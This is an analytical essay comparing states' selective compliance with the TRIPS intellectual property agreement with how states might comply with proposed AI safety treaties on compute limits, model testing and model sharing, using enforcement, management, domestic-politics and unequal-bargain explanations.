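# Uneven compliance with the TRIPS agreement and what it suggests for an AI safety treaty

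## What TRIPS requires and what an AI safety treaty would require

The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) is a treaty that sets minimum rules for patents, copyright, trademarks and other intellectual property (IP). Governments signed it in April 1994 as part of the founding of the World Trade Organization (WTO), and it came into force in 1995. It covers all 166 WTO members, though the poorest need not apply it in full until 2034, according to CSIS's *A Brief History of the International IP Regime*, a primer from a Washington think tank. Many members applied TRIPS late or in part. Others changed their laws, but copying continued much as before.

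That record is relevant to AI governance because an AI safety treaty would give governments a similar task. Researchers have proposed agreements under which states, including rivals such as the United States and China, would limit the computing power used to train AI models, submit models to outside testing, or share models and technology. Each would require a government to change what firms within its borders do and to convince other countries that it had done so. As of December 2026, no treaty containing any of these duties is in force, so this section compares draft clauses on AI with three decades of conduct under TRIPS.

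### A package that states had to take whole

International IP law is much older than TRIPS. Eleven countries signed the Paris Convention on patents, trademarks and industrial designs in 1883, and the Berne Convention on copyright followed three years later. By the mid-1980s there were about eighteen such treaties, and states could choose which to join. Carolyn Deere notes in *The TRIPS Implementation Game* (2008) that weak enforcement left governments wide discretion over how much protection they gave in practice.

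American drug, chemical, electronics, software and entertainment companies wanted firmer rules. The United States recruited Japan and the European Union, and together they put IP on the agenda of the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations of 1986–94 held under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor. Developing countries objected. Most of them imported technology, and people and organizations in rich countries held over eighty percent of the world's IP rights, so stronger rights looked like a transfer of money from poor countries to rich ones. In 2002 the World Bank roughly estimated that applying TRIPS would cost Brazil a net $530 million a year, India $903 million, China $5.1 billion and South Korea $15.3 billion.

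Developing countries signed partly because of pressure and limited capacity. Brazil and India, among the most vocal opponents, faced mounting political and trade threats from outside the negotiations. By Deere's count, no more than twenty developing countries had the staff and expertise to follow the IP talks closely. But developing countries also wanted better access to rich markets for their textiles and agricultural goods, and the deal closed when negotiators tied progress on those issues to acceptance of the IP rules, putting everything into a "single undertaking".

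The *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* put that bargain into a single package, which binds every member to TRIPS and to the agreements on goods, services and disputes. A state that joins must accept all of them, and a state that leaves, on six months' notice, leaves all of them. Only a few side agreements, on subjects such as civil aircraft and beef, stayed optional. A state also cannot exempt itself from an article of TRIPS unless the other members consent.

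So a government that disliked TRIPS had to weigh the whole package against staying outside the WTO. TRIPS did offer inducements, including extra time to comply, technical help and a promise that rich countries would encourage technology transfer to the poorest. Supporters also argued that stronger IP protection would attract foreign investment. The preamble commits members to settling IP disputes through multilateral procedures, which had some appeal for countries already facing unilateral trade threats. Still, if a government signed in order to export textiles, its signature is weak evidence that it wanted to prosecute software pirates.

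### The duties

The WTO's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (2017), the treaty text as amended that year, sets floors. Members may go higher, and lawyers call protection above the floor "TRIPS-plus". With some exceptions, a member must also treat foreign right holders at least as well as its own. The four kinds of right that matter most here look like this:

| Right | Minimum protection | Choices left to members |
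|---|---|---|
| Patents | Available for products and processes in all fields of technology, for at least 20 years from filing | May refuse patents on surgical methods, or on plants and animals other than micro-organisms; may license a patent without its owner's consent, on conditions |
| Copyright | Most Berne Convention standards, with software counted as a literary work; at least 50 years where the term does not depend on the author's life | Exceptions for special cases that do not conflict with normal exploitation or unreasonably harm the right holder |
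| Trademarks | Exclusive right to stop confusing use by others; registration for at least seven years, renewable without limit | Limited exceptions, such as fair use of descriptive terms; no compulsory licences |
| Trade secrets | Legal means to stop others from dishonestly taking or using information that is secret, valuable because secret, and reasonably guarded | Considerable discretion over the form of protection |

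Earlier treaties had far fewer rules on what happens when someone infringes a right. UNCTAD's *Enforcement* (2004), a handbook chapter from the United Nations trade and development body, explains that such rules were added because rights are worth little to their holder without procedures for enforcing them. Article 41 of TRIPS therefore requires members to have procedures that permit "effective action" against infringement, with remedies that deter further infringement. The procedures must be fair, and free of unnecessary cost and unwarranted delay. Article 61 also requires members to provide criminal penalties, in the form of prison or deterrent fines, at least for wilful trademark counterfeiting and copyright piracy "on a commercial scale". The article sets no numerical threshold for commercial scale.

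Article 41.5 limits these obligations. Members need not set up special IP courts, and the enforcement rules don't dictate how they divide resources between enforcing IP law and enforcing other laws. A government with adequate statutes and courts can give its police almost no money for piracy cases and cite this paragraph in its defense. It is unclear how far that defense would succeed, because Article 41 still calls for effective action. Deere observes that TRIPS has no legal or quantitative benchmark for measuring enforcement, and that few countries gather their own statistics on it.

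Article 1.1 also lets members choose how to implement TRIPS "within their own legal system and practice". *TRIPS Flexibilities relating to Enforcement* (2021), a guide from the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, interprets this freedom as covering the enforcement duties too. But Article 1.1 also requires members to give effect to the agreement, and the WTO's founding agreement separately obliges them to make their laws, regulations and administrative procedures conform to it.

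Outsiders learn about a member's compliance mainly from documents. Members must publish their IP laws and leading rulings, notify the laws to the Council for TRIPS, which is made up of WTO members, and answer written questions from one another. The council monitors compliance, but TRIPS gives it no inspectors. It is therefore quite easy to find out that a member lacks a required statute, but much harder to find out that its police aren't enforcing one. Article 73 also lets a member withhold any information whose disclosure "it considers" contrary to its essential security interests. Few patent files raise that problem, but many AI data centers would under an AI safety treaty.

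### From complaint to retaliation

Treaty enforcement is what other states or an international body do to make a state keep its promises. At the WTO, it starts with a complaint from a government, and there is no prosecutor to bring cases independently. If a foreign state ignores a company's patents, the company has to persuade its own government to file a complaint.

Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, the complaining member first asks for consultations. The other side has 10 days to reply and 30 to begin talking. If 60 days pass without a settlement, the complainant can have a panel set up, normally of three trade experts. More than half of all disputes end amicably without a panel, according to a WTO brochure.

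A panel should report within six months, and no later than nine months after it is established. Either party can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal of seven people, which has 60 days to rule, or 90 at most. The ruling then goes to the Dispute Settlement Body, where all members sit, and takes effect unless they reject it by consensus, which the winner alone can prevent. The GATT procedure was weaker. According to the WTO, it had no fixed timetables, and losers could block rulings more easily.

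Governments can now block panel reports again, by appealing them. The Appellate Body lost the quorum it needs for new appeals in December 2019, after the United States had refused to approve new members. The rules forbid adoption of a panel report until any appeal is complete, so an appeal now stalls the case.

A member that loses a dispute must bring the offending measure into line with the agreement. If it cannot do so at once, it gets a "reasonable period", for which arbitrators use a guideline of at most 15 months. If it still does not comply, it can offer compensation, which is voluntary. If the two sides cannot agree on compensation, the complainant may ask the Dispute Settlement Body for permission to retaliate by withdrawing trade benefits. Retaliation can widen from the same sector to other sectors and then to other agreements, according to a flow chart from WKO, the Austrian chamber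 of commerce. A country injured over patents might therefore put tariffs on shoes from the offending country. If the offender objects to the proposed amount of retaliation, the question goes to arbitration.

The formal limits allow about two months for consultations, twelve months from the creation of a panel to the adoption of an appealed ruling, and fifteen months to comply. The first lawful penalty therefore comes about 29 months after the complaint, and the procedure does not penalize the offender for the delay. Real cases can take longer. The Cato Institute (2019) found that early disputes kept close to the timetable but that practice later departed from many of the deadlines. The full detection lag, from the start of a breach to the first penalty that other states impose, is longer still because it includes the time those states took to notice the breach and decide to complain.

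### What counts as a breach

Writers on TRIPS often use "enforcement" and "compliance" for several different things. Suppose, for example, that a factory presses pirated films for sale. When the legislature makes commercial piracy a crime, it is implementing Article 61, which means putting a treaty duty into national law and institutions. When police raid the factory and a prosecutor charges the owner, that is domestic enforcement. If a foreign government takes the country to the WTO because such raids never happen, that is treaty enforcement.

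Judging compliance means comparing a state's overall conduct, in law and in practice, with what the treaty requires. A country that passes the statute Article 61 requires and never uses it has implemented the article, but may have complied only on paper. A factory owner who breaks that statute violates national law but not TRIPS, which binds states.

Even with these terms fixed, a case can be hard to judge, because an outsider who sees only that the police haven't raided the factory can't tell why. If the government told them not to, a complaint looks strong. But if they have only forty officers and a surge in murders to investigate, the government can reasonably cite Article 41.5 in its defense.

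TRIPS also contains options, now usually called flexibilities, that a member can use without breaching the agreement. The best known is the compulsory licence, a government's permission for someone to use a patent without its owner's consent. Under Article 31, the would-be user must normally have tried to get a licence on reasonable terms first, though a government can waive this in an emergency or for public non-commercial use. The licence must mainly serve the domestic market (an amendment now allows some exports of medicines), the owner must receive adequate payment, and the decision must be open to independent review. A health ministry that meets these conditions when it licenses a local copy of a patented drug is complying with TRIPS even if the manufacturer objects, but it would be in breach if it refused to pay the manufacturer anything.

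Governments disagree about what many TRIPS provisions require. Deere reports that developing countries considered some laws consistent with TRIPS that rich countries thought fell below its minimum, and that developing countries saw some rich-country readings of the minimum as demands for more than they had agreed to. Countries also mixed their approaches. Brazil, for example, wrote broad grounds for compulsory licensing into its patent law and gave copyright a longer term than TRIPS requires. Neither choice is a breach in itself, so counting every departure from American or European practice as a breach would overstate non-compliance. For an AI treaty, the selective implementation that matters is carrying out some duties while delaying, narrowing or ignoring others.

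### Three kinds of AI commitment

There is little binding international law on AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) identifies a 2024 Council of Europe convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law as the first binding treaty on the subject, and notes that many other initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. It reviews proposals published since 2023 and adds an outline treaty of its own. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is stricter and more detailed. It was published on the companion website to a book that argues for halting the development of superintelligent AI, and its drafters say that they are not policymakers and that their numbers are guesses. Both documents are useful here because they contain provisions specific enough for a state to violate.

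A compute limit caps the amount of calculation used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step. Article IV of the If Anyone Builds It draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and requires states to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 in advance to a new international agency. Smaller runs are unrestricted. The draft also requires states to use a declared and monitored site for any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

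By the draft's figure for chip speed, a cluster just under the size limit, with about 16 H100s, would have to run continuously at full speed for about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP and break the ban. It could reach 10^22 FLOP, and so break the reporting rule, in about a week.

Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds for regulation ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Their own proposed treaty would leave the number to government AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models. Any threshold would have to be revised as better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, whereas a twenty-year patent term can stay fixed.

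An evaluation commitment obliges developers to let someone test their models for dangerous abilities or behavior, and obliges the state to act on the result. Scholefield and colleagues put this commitment at the core of their proposed treaty. For any model above the compute threshold, safety institutes or other public bodies would run tests during development, with enough access to examine the model's inner workings as well as its answers. The institutes would have to be convinced that the model poses no unacceptable risk. If they found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to ensure that development paused.

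The treaty would also have accredited private auditors check developers' security and risk management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute each uses. States would verify compliance through customs and financial records, remote sensing, chip tracking and on-site inspections. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and its designers think it can work only if both the United States and China take part.

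Someone has to judge what counts as an "unacceptable risk", much as someone has to judge what counts as "effective action" under Article 41 of TRIPS. For the most sensitive tests, that may have to be the developer's own government, because a safety institute may get deep access only to models built in its own jurisdiction. States would then have to accept one another's results. In effect, an American institute would vouch to China for American models, and a Chinese body would vouch to the United States for Chinese ones.

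Model-sharing means giving another state or its firms access to a model, to its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or to the knowledge needed to build it. The published texts contain much less on this. The nearest thing to a concrete duty is again in Article IV of the If Anyone Builds It draft, which requires a state to give the agency, on request, a monitored model's checkpoints (copies saved during training) and its final version. But the agency is an inspectorate that may not pass on information about declared training runs unless it finds a violation, and another article forbids states to share banned research.

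Scholefield and colleagues discuss sharing the benefits of AI as a way to attract states that are not at the frontier. They list benefit sharing and trade among the most promising incentives, but their treaty's provisions include neither. By contrast, Article 66.2 of TRIPS creates a duty to encourage technology transfer to the poorest members. A duty to share models with a rival remains largely hypothetical, so forecasts about it deserve less confidence than forecasts about compute or testing.

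The two AI texts also differ on how to respond to a breach. The Scholefield treaty leaves enforcement, including of pauses, to the states themselves. The If Anyone Builds It draft sets out a much faster procedure than the WTO's. A state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If a majority of a 15-member council votes for an inspection, the state must open the suspected site within 24 hours. Penalties begin with closer monitoring and sanctions and extend, as a last resort, to sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. The draft also sets a presumption against selling AI chips to states outside the treaty, which is its closest equivalent to the textile bargain of 1994.

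The draft treaty also leaves states some lawful flexibility. A state whose laboratories each keep fifteen H100s, unconnected to any others, would comply. The draft prohibits networking such stockpiles into a larger cluster or rotating them among sites to defeat monitoring, but the permitted and prohibited arrangements could look much the same from outside the building.

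## Four explanations of why states sign and then comply selectively

A government that signs a treaty and applies only part of it may be cheating, short of staff, protecting a domestic industry, or delaying terms that a stronger country forced on it. Scholars have built a general explanation of selective compliance on each of these possibilities. The right response depends on the cause, since a penalty that would stop a government from cheating would not help a patent office that has no examiners.

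Enforcement and management are the two best-known explanations. The debate between them dates from the early and mid-1990s and drew mostly on treaties about arms, trade and pollution. Its main texts appeared before most developing countries had to apply TRIPS, so their claims can serve as forecasts of compliance with it. The explanation from unequal bargaining came largely from people who studied intellectual property and were critical of what they found.

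### Enforcement: states keep the promises that cost them little

By the early 1990s a number of scholars had concluded that states usually keep their treaties and that threats of punishment have little to do with it. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996) accepts the first claim but disputes the second, arguing that states that can't count on enforcement may choose easier treaties. The paper illustrates this with a school board member who attends concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and in a district that has cut nothing. Both sets of orchestras make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She hasn't checked what they played, and orchestras with little time to rehearse pick easier music.

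A high compliance rate therefore means little until one knows the treaty's "depth of cooperation", which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues modeled two countries that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without an agreement. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent survives if each side expects two periods of punishment for cheating. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Even the threat of permanent punishment supports a cut of only about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they chose, but deeper cuts would need longer punishment under other payoffs too. In their account, a punishment works if the offender loses at least as much from it as they gained by cheating. Whether it also matches the harm to the victim affects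 how fair it is, but not whether it deters cheating.

They then looked for deep treaties that lacked enforcement and found few. SALT II, the 1979 American-Soviet arms treaty, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that required them. Trade rules did get stricter over the decades, but penalties also became easier to impose. GATT members used sanctions only once, while the WTO made permission to retaliate almost automatic.

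Oil tankers are the best single case for scholars who think punishment matters for compliance, partly because scholars who doubted its value had cited the same case. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit or more. A new convention then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which an inspector can see in port. Owners complied almost perfectly, though the tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo. The scholars who doubted the value of punishment attributed this to transparency. But a port could now also detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its owner about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fine for a spill.

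Downs and colleagues conceded that some arms treaties from the end of the Cold War made large cuts with no provisions for enforcement. They suggested that these treaties may be shallower than they look, because the Soviet system that would have kept building weapons no longer existed. That is plausible, but it shows how much the theory depends on a guess about what would have happened without the treaties, and a defender can always adjust the guess. They also agreed that new technology, prices and ideas had done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined, but argued that governments know much less about how to manipulate ideas than about how to impose penalties.

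They mentioned "the WTO's new rules governing intellectual property" as a case where methods that suit easy agreements might fail. TRIPS required little change from the United States, whose companies had campaigned for it, but a lot from a country that had never granted patents on medicines. If the enforcement view is right, compliance should be worst where the required change was largest and the threat of a penalty weakest. It should also be worse for duties that foreigners can't easily observe, such as conducting police raids, than for passing statutes, which they can read.

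A clean compliance record under an AI treaty would be hard to interpret for the same reason. If governments set a compute limit above anything their laboratories plan to train, all of them will comply and no laboratory will change its plans. A limit that forces a leading laboratory to cancel a run it has already paid for would be a deep commitment, and enforcing it would require fast detection and heavy penalties.

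### How long a cheater can go uncaught

*Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1998), presents a formal model of treaties that includes the time it takes to detect cheating. Two states bargain over which deal to adopt, then decide continuously whether to keep it. Each would gain in the short run by cheating while the other complies. Neither can detect or respond to the other's cheating until a fixed time has passed, which Fearon calls the detection lag. Without this lag, neither state would gain from cheating, so there would be no enforcement problem.

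A simplified version uses four quantities. A state that cheats gains g a year compared with complying. After L years the other states respond, and the cheating state loses s every year from then on, also compared with complying. It values next year's gains and losses at a fraction d of this year's, where d is the yearly discount factor. If d is 0.9, a $100 cost due next year counts the same in today's decision as a $90 cost now.

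The value today of the gains is

g + gd + gd² + … + gd^(L−1) = g(1 − d^L) / (1 − d)

and the value today of the later losses is

sd^L + sd^(L+1) + … = sd^L / (1 − d).

Compliance pays if the losses are at least as large as the gains. The term (1 − d) cancels, which leaves sd^L ≥ g(1 − d^L), or

d^L ≥ g / (g + s).

Solving for L gives the longest lag at which compliance is still worthwhile, which is ln(1 + s/g) / ln(1/d). The result is the same if gains and losses accrue continuously, so L need not be a whole number of years. At d = 0.9, the longest lags are as follows.

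| Yearly gain from cheating | g / (g + s) | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the later yearly loss (g = s) | 0.50 | 6.6 years |
| Three times the loss (g = 3s) | 0.75 | 2.7 years |
| Nine times the loss (g = 9s) | 0.90 | 1 year |

So slow punishment can deter violations when the temptation is modest, because the gain stops but the loss goes on forever. The tolerable lag shrinks quickly as the temptation grows, and it also shrinks as governments become less patient. At d = 0.8, the lag in the first row falls from 6.6 years to 3.1, and a government that expects to lose the next election may well be less patient than that.

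These numbers rest on strong assumptions:

- Gains and losses stay the same from year to year.
- Others are certain to detect the breach after L years, and never punish a state that has complied.
- The punishers act as soon as they know, and keep the punishment up forever even though it costs them something.
- The state makes one calculation as a single actor.

Fearon, too, assumed permanent punishment for convenience, and reported that none of his main results depended critically on it. The assumption matters a good deal in the simple version here, because if the punishers stop after a few years, the tolerable lag is shorter than in the table and may be zero. The assumption of steady gains is the weakest one for AI, because a few months of illicit training might bring a lasting lead.

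The WTO's formal timetable allows about 29 months from complaint to first lawful retaliation. By a rough calculation with d = 0.9, retaliation after that lag deters breaches worth up to about 3.4 times the later yearly loss, assuming someone complains on the day the breach begins. In practice, cases take longer. *The Remedy Gap* (Brewster 2011) found that, for cases brought between 2005 and 2009, the time from composing a panel to adopting an appeal ruling averaged more than two years, against a timetable of one year. An extra year lowers the ratio to about 2.3.

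The larger difference is that WTO retaliation isn't permanent, and a state can avoid it altogether. As Brewster explains, the complainant may retaliate only if the offender still hasn't complied at the end of the process, and only for harm that continues after that point. Vidigal (2025), in *Not So Member-driven After All*, traces this forward-looking rule to the GATT's secretariat in the 1950s and 1960s, and notes that nearly every trade agreement now copies it. A state that plans to withdraw the offending measure at the last moment can therefore breach for several years without facing retaliation. In the model, s is zero for such a state, so compliance requires d^L to be at least 1, which is possible only if L is zero.

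Brewster doesn't think most governments plan it that way. Many litigate because they honestly disagree about the rules, and a breach can damage a state's reputation or bring informal reprisals, so the true s is rarely zero. But the gap gives a respondent little reason to settle early. She suggests that complainants win so often because governments therefore keep fighting cases they expect to lose.

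WTO arbitrators also match retaliation to the complainant's injury, whereas the enforcement view implies that it should be large enough to deter violations. If free copying is worth more to the offender than it costs the foreign owner, even prompt retaliation won't deter it. Some trade scholars whom Brewster cites think the system's designers meant to permit such breaches, much as contract law lets a party break a contract and pay damages. That may be tolerable for patents, but few people would design a treaty on dangerous AI that way.

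Fearon's model also implies that governments have no reason to bargain hard if they expect that no deal on offer could be enforced. They may hold out forever, or agree to whatever the other side wants without intending to do it. An easy negotiation over a future treaty could therefore be a sign that governments don't expect it to be enforced.

### Management: governments mostly mean to comply

The scholars whom Downs and colleagues were attacking also had a good case. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993) begins with the reasons why governments normally keep their promises. Reconsidering every commitment whenever circumstances change would take up officials' time, and bureaucracies run on rules anyway. Modern treaties also tend to reflect what states want, because they follow years of negotiation within and between governments. The American position on protecting the ozone layer, for example,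 had to satisfy at least nine departments and agencies before anyone presented it to another country. Finally, officials, like other people, generally think they ought to obey the law.

Chayes and Chayes called the tendency of states to comply a background assumption, which they did not claim to have proved. They argued that the opposite claim, that states comply only when it suits them, is equally impossible to test in general. They did cite a survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who found only forty interesting cases in which the government seriously considered breaking an inconvenient commitment.

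If deliberate breach is rare, most apparent breaches must have other causes. Chayes and Chayes name three, one of which is ambiguity. The GATT banned import quotas, so lawyers in the Nixon administration arranged for Japanese steelmakers to limit their own exports "voluntarily". A reasonable lawyer could argue either that this violated the agreement or that it didn't.

The second explanation is weak capacity, which matters most for treaties whose main targets are private firms. Any state can obey a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests by not holding them. To cut sulphur emissions, a state needs laws, regulations, engineers, inspectors and money, and must then change the behavior of every power company and driver. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of the chemicals it covers. Most of the others were developing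 countries that couldn't produce the data without help. Rich states fall short as well. Iraq's nuclear weapons program bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, which were presumably trying as hard as any country to control such exports.

The third cause is time. Social and economic change is slow, so a state that is moving toward compliance can look like a violator a few years after signing.

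Chayes and Chayes also doubted that perfect compliance is a sensible goal. Most American police forces tolerate drivers who go about ten miles an hour over the limit, and treaty partners similarly tolerate some violations. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk, seven hundred kilometers from the nearest border, though its missile-defense treaty with the United States allowed such radars only at the edge of national territory. Washington complained for years, but the treaty stayed in force throughout, and Moscow eventually admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar.

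The management view fits TRIPS fairly well. The agreement calls for "effective action" without defining it, regulates private conduct, and requires patent offices, courts and trained officials that many members lacked. If the view is right, shortfalls should be largest in the poorest countries and should shrink over time and with outside help. More specifically, a state that is merely short of staff should neglect the duties that are expensive to administer, whether or not it likes them. If it does well on the rules that help its own firms and poorly only on those that help foreigners, lack of capacity does not explain the pattern.

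The United States and China have plenty of officials and engineers, so on the management view, an AI treaty between them would run into trouble mainly because of vague terms such as "unacceptable risk" and private laboratories that governments only partly control. Chayes and Chayes describe a similar problem. While the Reagan administration was developing space-based missile defenses, a Defense Department legal unit conscientiously checked each planned test against detailed internal rules to keep it within the missile-defense treaty. But the rules were secret and often depended on design limits that no outsider could observe. Chayes and Chayes doubted that the United States would have accepted the same assurance from the Soviet Union. An American or Chinese institute that vouches for its own country's models would be asking the other country for that kind of trust.

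The weakness of this view is that almost any breach can be redescribed as a misunderstanding. Downs and colleagues pointed to the naval treaty that the great powers negotiated in Washington after the First World War. The Japanese battleship Yamato was 95 percent heavier than announced. Misreading the treaty can't explain a gap that large, and a navy that can build such a ship doesn't lack capacity.

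### Domestic interests: who at home wants the rule

The explanations so far treat the state as a single actor that is either tempted to break its commitments or lacks the capacity to meet them, but within a government some people want to carry out a treaty duty and others want it forgotten. Chayes and Chayes observed that officials who opposed a treaty usually reappear when it is time to implement it and argue over what each word means.

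Much of the trade evidence that Downs and colleagues collected also fits this explanation. European payments to oilseed processors, American sugar quotas, Japanese limits on beef and citrus imports, and Canadian limits on exporting unprocessed fish all broke GATT rules. Ambiguity and weak capacity explain few such cases. Governments broke the rules because organized producers wanted protection and rewarded politicians who supplied it, while the consumers who paid for it were too scattered to object.

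This also affects penalties. Downs and colleagues argued that leaders who expect to need an occasional breach will agree only to mild penalties. These would be high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to allow it at times, such as during a recession, when leaders would gain more from interest groups by granting protection than they would lose at the polls. Domestic politics therefore partly determines the loss s in the model above. Calls for tougher enforcement overlook this if they don't ask why governments chose weak enforcement.

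Domestic politics can also work in a treaty's favor. Dai's 2000 dissertation, *Compliance without Carrots or Sticks*, examined domestic enforcement under treaties that have no formal enforcement of their own. People who benefit from a rule have reasons to watch whether their government applies it, and they can complain, sue or vote. Unlike foreign governments, they also live in the country. A related family of theories, which Simmons described in a 1998 review, links compliance to a state's type of government and often to liberal beliefs about law. Those theories would imply that a liberal democracy behaves much the same way under every rule, whereas a theory of interest groups allows it to enforce one article of a treaty and ignore the next.

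Which TRIPS rules a country complies with should then depend on its industries. A government whose voters include film producers and musicians should be keener to protect copyright than one whose citizens only buy films and music. Where local firms make cheap copies of foreign drugs, we would expect patent law to be late, narrow or full of exceptions. Since most IP rights belonged to owners in rich countries, most TRIPS rules would have had few local defenders elsewhere. When a country's industries change, its enforcement should change too, even without new pressure from abroad.

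A compute limit in an AI treaty would burden a few laboratories, chip companies and perhaps armed forces, all of which know exactly what they would lose, while its benefits would be spread over everyone. States would probably comply better with duties that some organized group wants, such as rules that also bind a competitor.

This explanation can fit any outcome if a researcher assumes that some group wanted a rule whenever a government enforces it, and that some group opposed it whenever the government doesn't. To test the explanation, the researcher has to identify the groups and their strength before looking at compliance.

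### Unequal bargain: states resist terms they never chose

The last explanation concerns why states signed in the first place. In *Who Owns the Knowledge Economy?*, Drahos and Braithwaite argue that countries with little to gain from TRIPS agreed to it because a small group of American businessmen captured their government's trade agenda and American trade power then crushed resistance abroad. Heald's *Mowing the Playing Field* gives a milder account, treating TRIPS as a condition that even the poorest countries accepted to join the WTO.

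*Negotiating Intellectual Property Rights* (Drahos, 2001) describes how the United States put trade pressure on Brazil during the TRIPS talks. Section 301 of American trade law lets the government punish foreign practices that it considers unfair. In July 1987 the US Trade Representative opened a case against Brazil, which did not grant patents on medicines. In October 1988 the United States raised tariffs on Brazilian paper, drugs and consumer electronics. Brazil's president promised new legislation in June 1990, and the tariffs ended on July 2. At the talks in Geneva, India noticed that Brazil was supporting it less. The US Trade Act of 1988 had also made resistance in multilateral talks one of the grounds for singling out a country, so a government's arguments in the negotiations could be enough to bring sanctions.

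One reason an unequal deal could affect conduct years later is that it gives the loser more reason to cheat. In Fearon's model, suppose that two states share a benefit worth 1 a year, that cheating is worth 1.5 a year while it lasts, and that a breakdown of cooperation leaves each with -0.5 a year. A state with half the benefit gains 1 a year by cheating and later loses 1 a year, so at d = 0.9 it complies if the lag between cheating and breakdown is at most 6.6 years. A state with a quarter of the benefit gains 1.25 and later loses 0.75, so the longest lag at which it complies is about 4.5 years.

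But a power imbalance also has the opposite effect. If the weaker state would lose 1 a year from a breakdown instead of 0.5, its tolerable lag returns to 6.6 years. Weak states put up with bad deals because having no deal is worse. So unfair terms alone don't explain non-compliance by countries that depend on American markets.

States could comply selectively because passing a law is easier than enforcing it. A new statute costs little, and the Trade Representative's office can read it. Years of raids and prosecutions cost far more and are much harder to check from Washington. A government that wants the threat to go away but sees no merit in the policy will pass the law without enforcing it. Sell (1995), in *Intellectual property protection and antitrust in the developing world*, found this pattern in the years before TRIPS took effect. Developing countries changed their IP policies only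 because the United States coerced them, and then complied on paper but not in practice. In antitrust policy, where powerful states had not used overt coercion, Sell found that learning and voluntary choice better explained what countries did.

Sell's comparison is suggestive, but the two policies differ in more than the amount of coercion. Stronger IP rights send money abroad, whereas antitrust law can be used against foreign companies, so a government might implement antitrust policy more willingly than IP protection even without outside pressure on either.

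This explanation also involves broken promises by the stronger side. Negotiators from rich countries, and the GATT's own secretariat, had told developing countries that a multilateral agreement might bring limits on Section 301. According to Drahos, the Section 301 process instead grew after 1995. The United States pressed countries to apply TRIPS before their transition periods ended. In its 2000 review it named 59 countries whose IP protection it found unsatisfactory, and American law allowed it to criticize even countries that complied with TRIPS. A government in that position could reasonably question what it had gained by signing.

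Drahos also records how coercion is limited by the harm it can do to the country using it. Tariffs on Brazil risked hurting American companies that manufactured there. An American copyright lobby complained in the mid-1990s that the Trade Representative had never formally acted on any of the industry's petitions to strip Caribbean countries of trade benefits over IP. Pressure this intense and selective would leave many governments with no strong reason to comply and little goodwill.

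If this view is right, compliance with TRIPS should depend on how a country came to accept its duties and on whether richer members kept theirs, such as the duty to encourage technology transfer to the poorest members. Under an AI treaty, noncompliance should come from states that gave up the chance to build advanced models in return for benefits they never received. A limit that preserved an American lead would give China a similar grievance, and China would have far more means to act on it than Brazil had in 1988.

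### Where the explanations disagree

Many TRIPS cases fit all four explanations. Suppose a poor country with few police, no software industry and no foreign government threatening it accepted TRIPS in order to export shirts. Under all four, we would expect it to pass a piracy law and not enforce it. We need unusual cases to tell the explanations apart: rich states that break clear rules, poor states that comply early, and countries that comply carefully with one part of TRIPS while neglecting another.

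The four explanations differ most over which duties a state will neglect. If enforcement matters most, the state will neglect duties whose violation is hard to observe or goes unpunished. If the problem is a shortage of capacity, it will neglect duties that are expensive to administer. If the cause is domestic politics, it will neglect rules without local supporters, and if the cause is an unequal bargain, it will neglect terms it opposed during the negotiations. These categories often overlap, but not always. For example, compliance on drug patents is easy to observe from abroad because the law is public and manufacturers watch closely, but in some countries these patents have powerful domestic opponents.

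The four explanations also differ on what an outside threat does. In the enforcement view, a credible threat changes conduct, whereas if governments resent the bargain, it mostly changes statutes. If domestic groups decide the matter, a threat works when it gives some of them a reason to support compliance. Tariffs on Brazilian paper, for example, gave paper exporters a reason to care about drug patents, which did not otherwise affect them. If the problem is a shortage of trained officials, a threat achieves little and may reduce the goodwill that technical help depends on.

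The explanations also differ on whether the way a state came to sign affects its later compliance. In the detection-lag model, a state considers only future payoffs, so if those are the same, it does not matter whether the state signed willingly or under duress. Drahos and Sell give reasons to think that it does matter. Chayes and Chayes come surprisingly close to this view, arguing that when non-compliance is endemic, the original bargain probably failed to reflect the interests of the states bound by it.

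Each explanation can be wrong in ways that someone could observe, both in the TRIPS record and under a future AI treaty.

| Explanation | What would count against it under TRIPS | What would count against it under an AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Countries that had to change a great deal change their conduct as well as their laws, though no one threatens them; or threatened countries do no better than similar unthreatened ones | A state cancels a training run that it badly wants, though it could have hidden the run for years and faced only a mild penalty |
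| Management | Capable states break clear rules; or countries that receive time, money and training go on neglecting the same duties | A state with ample staff hides a data center after both sides have agreed on what the rule means |
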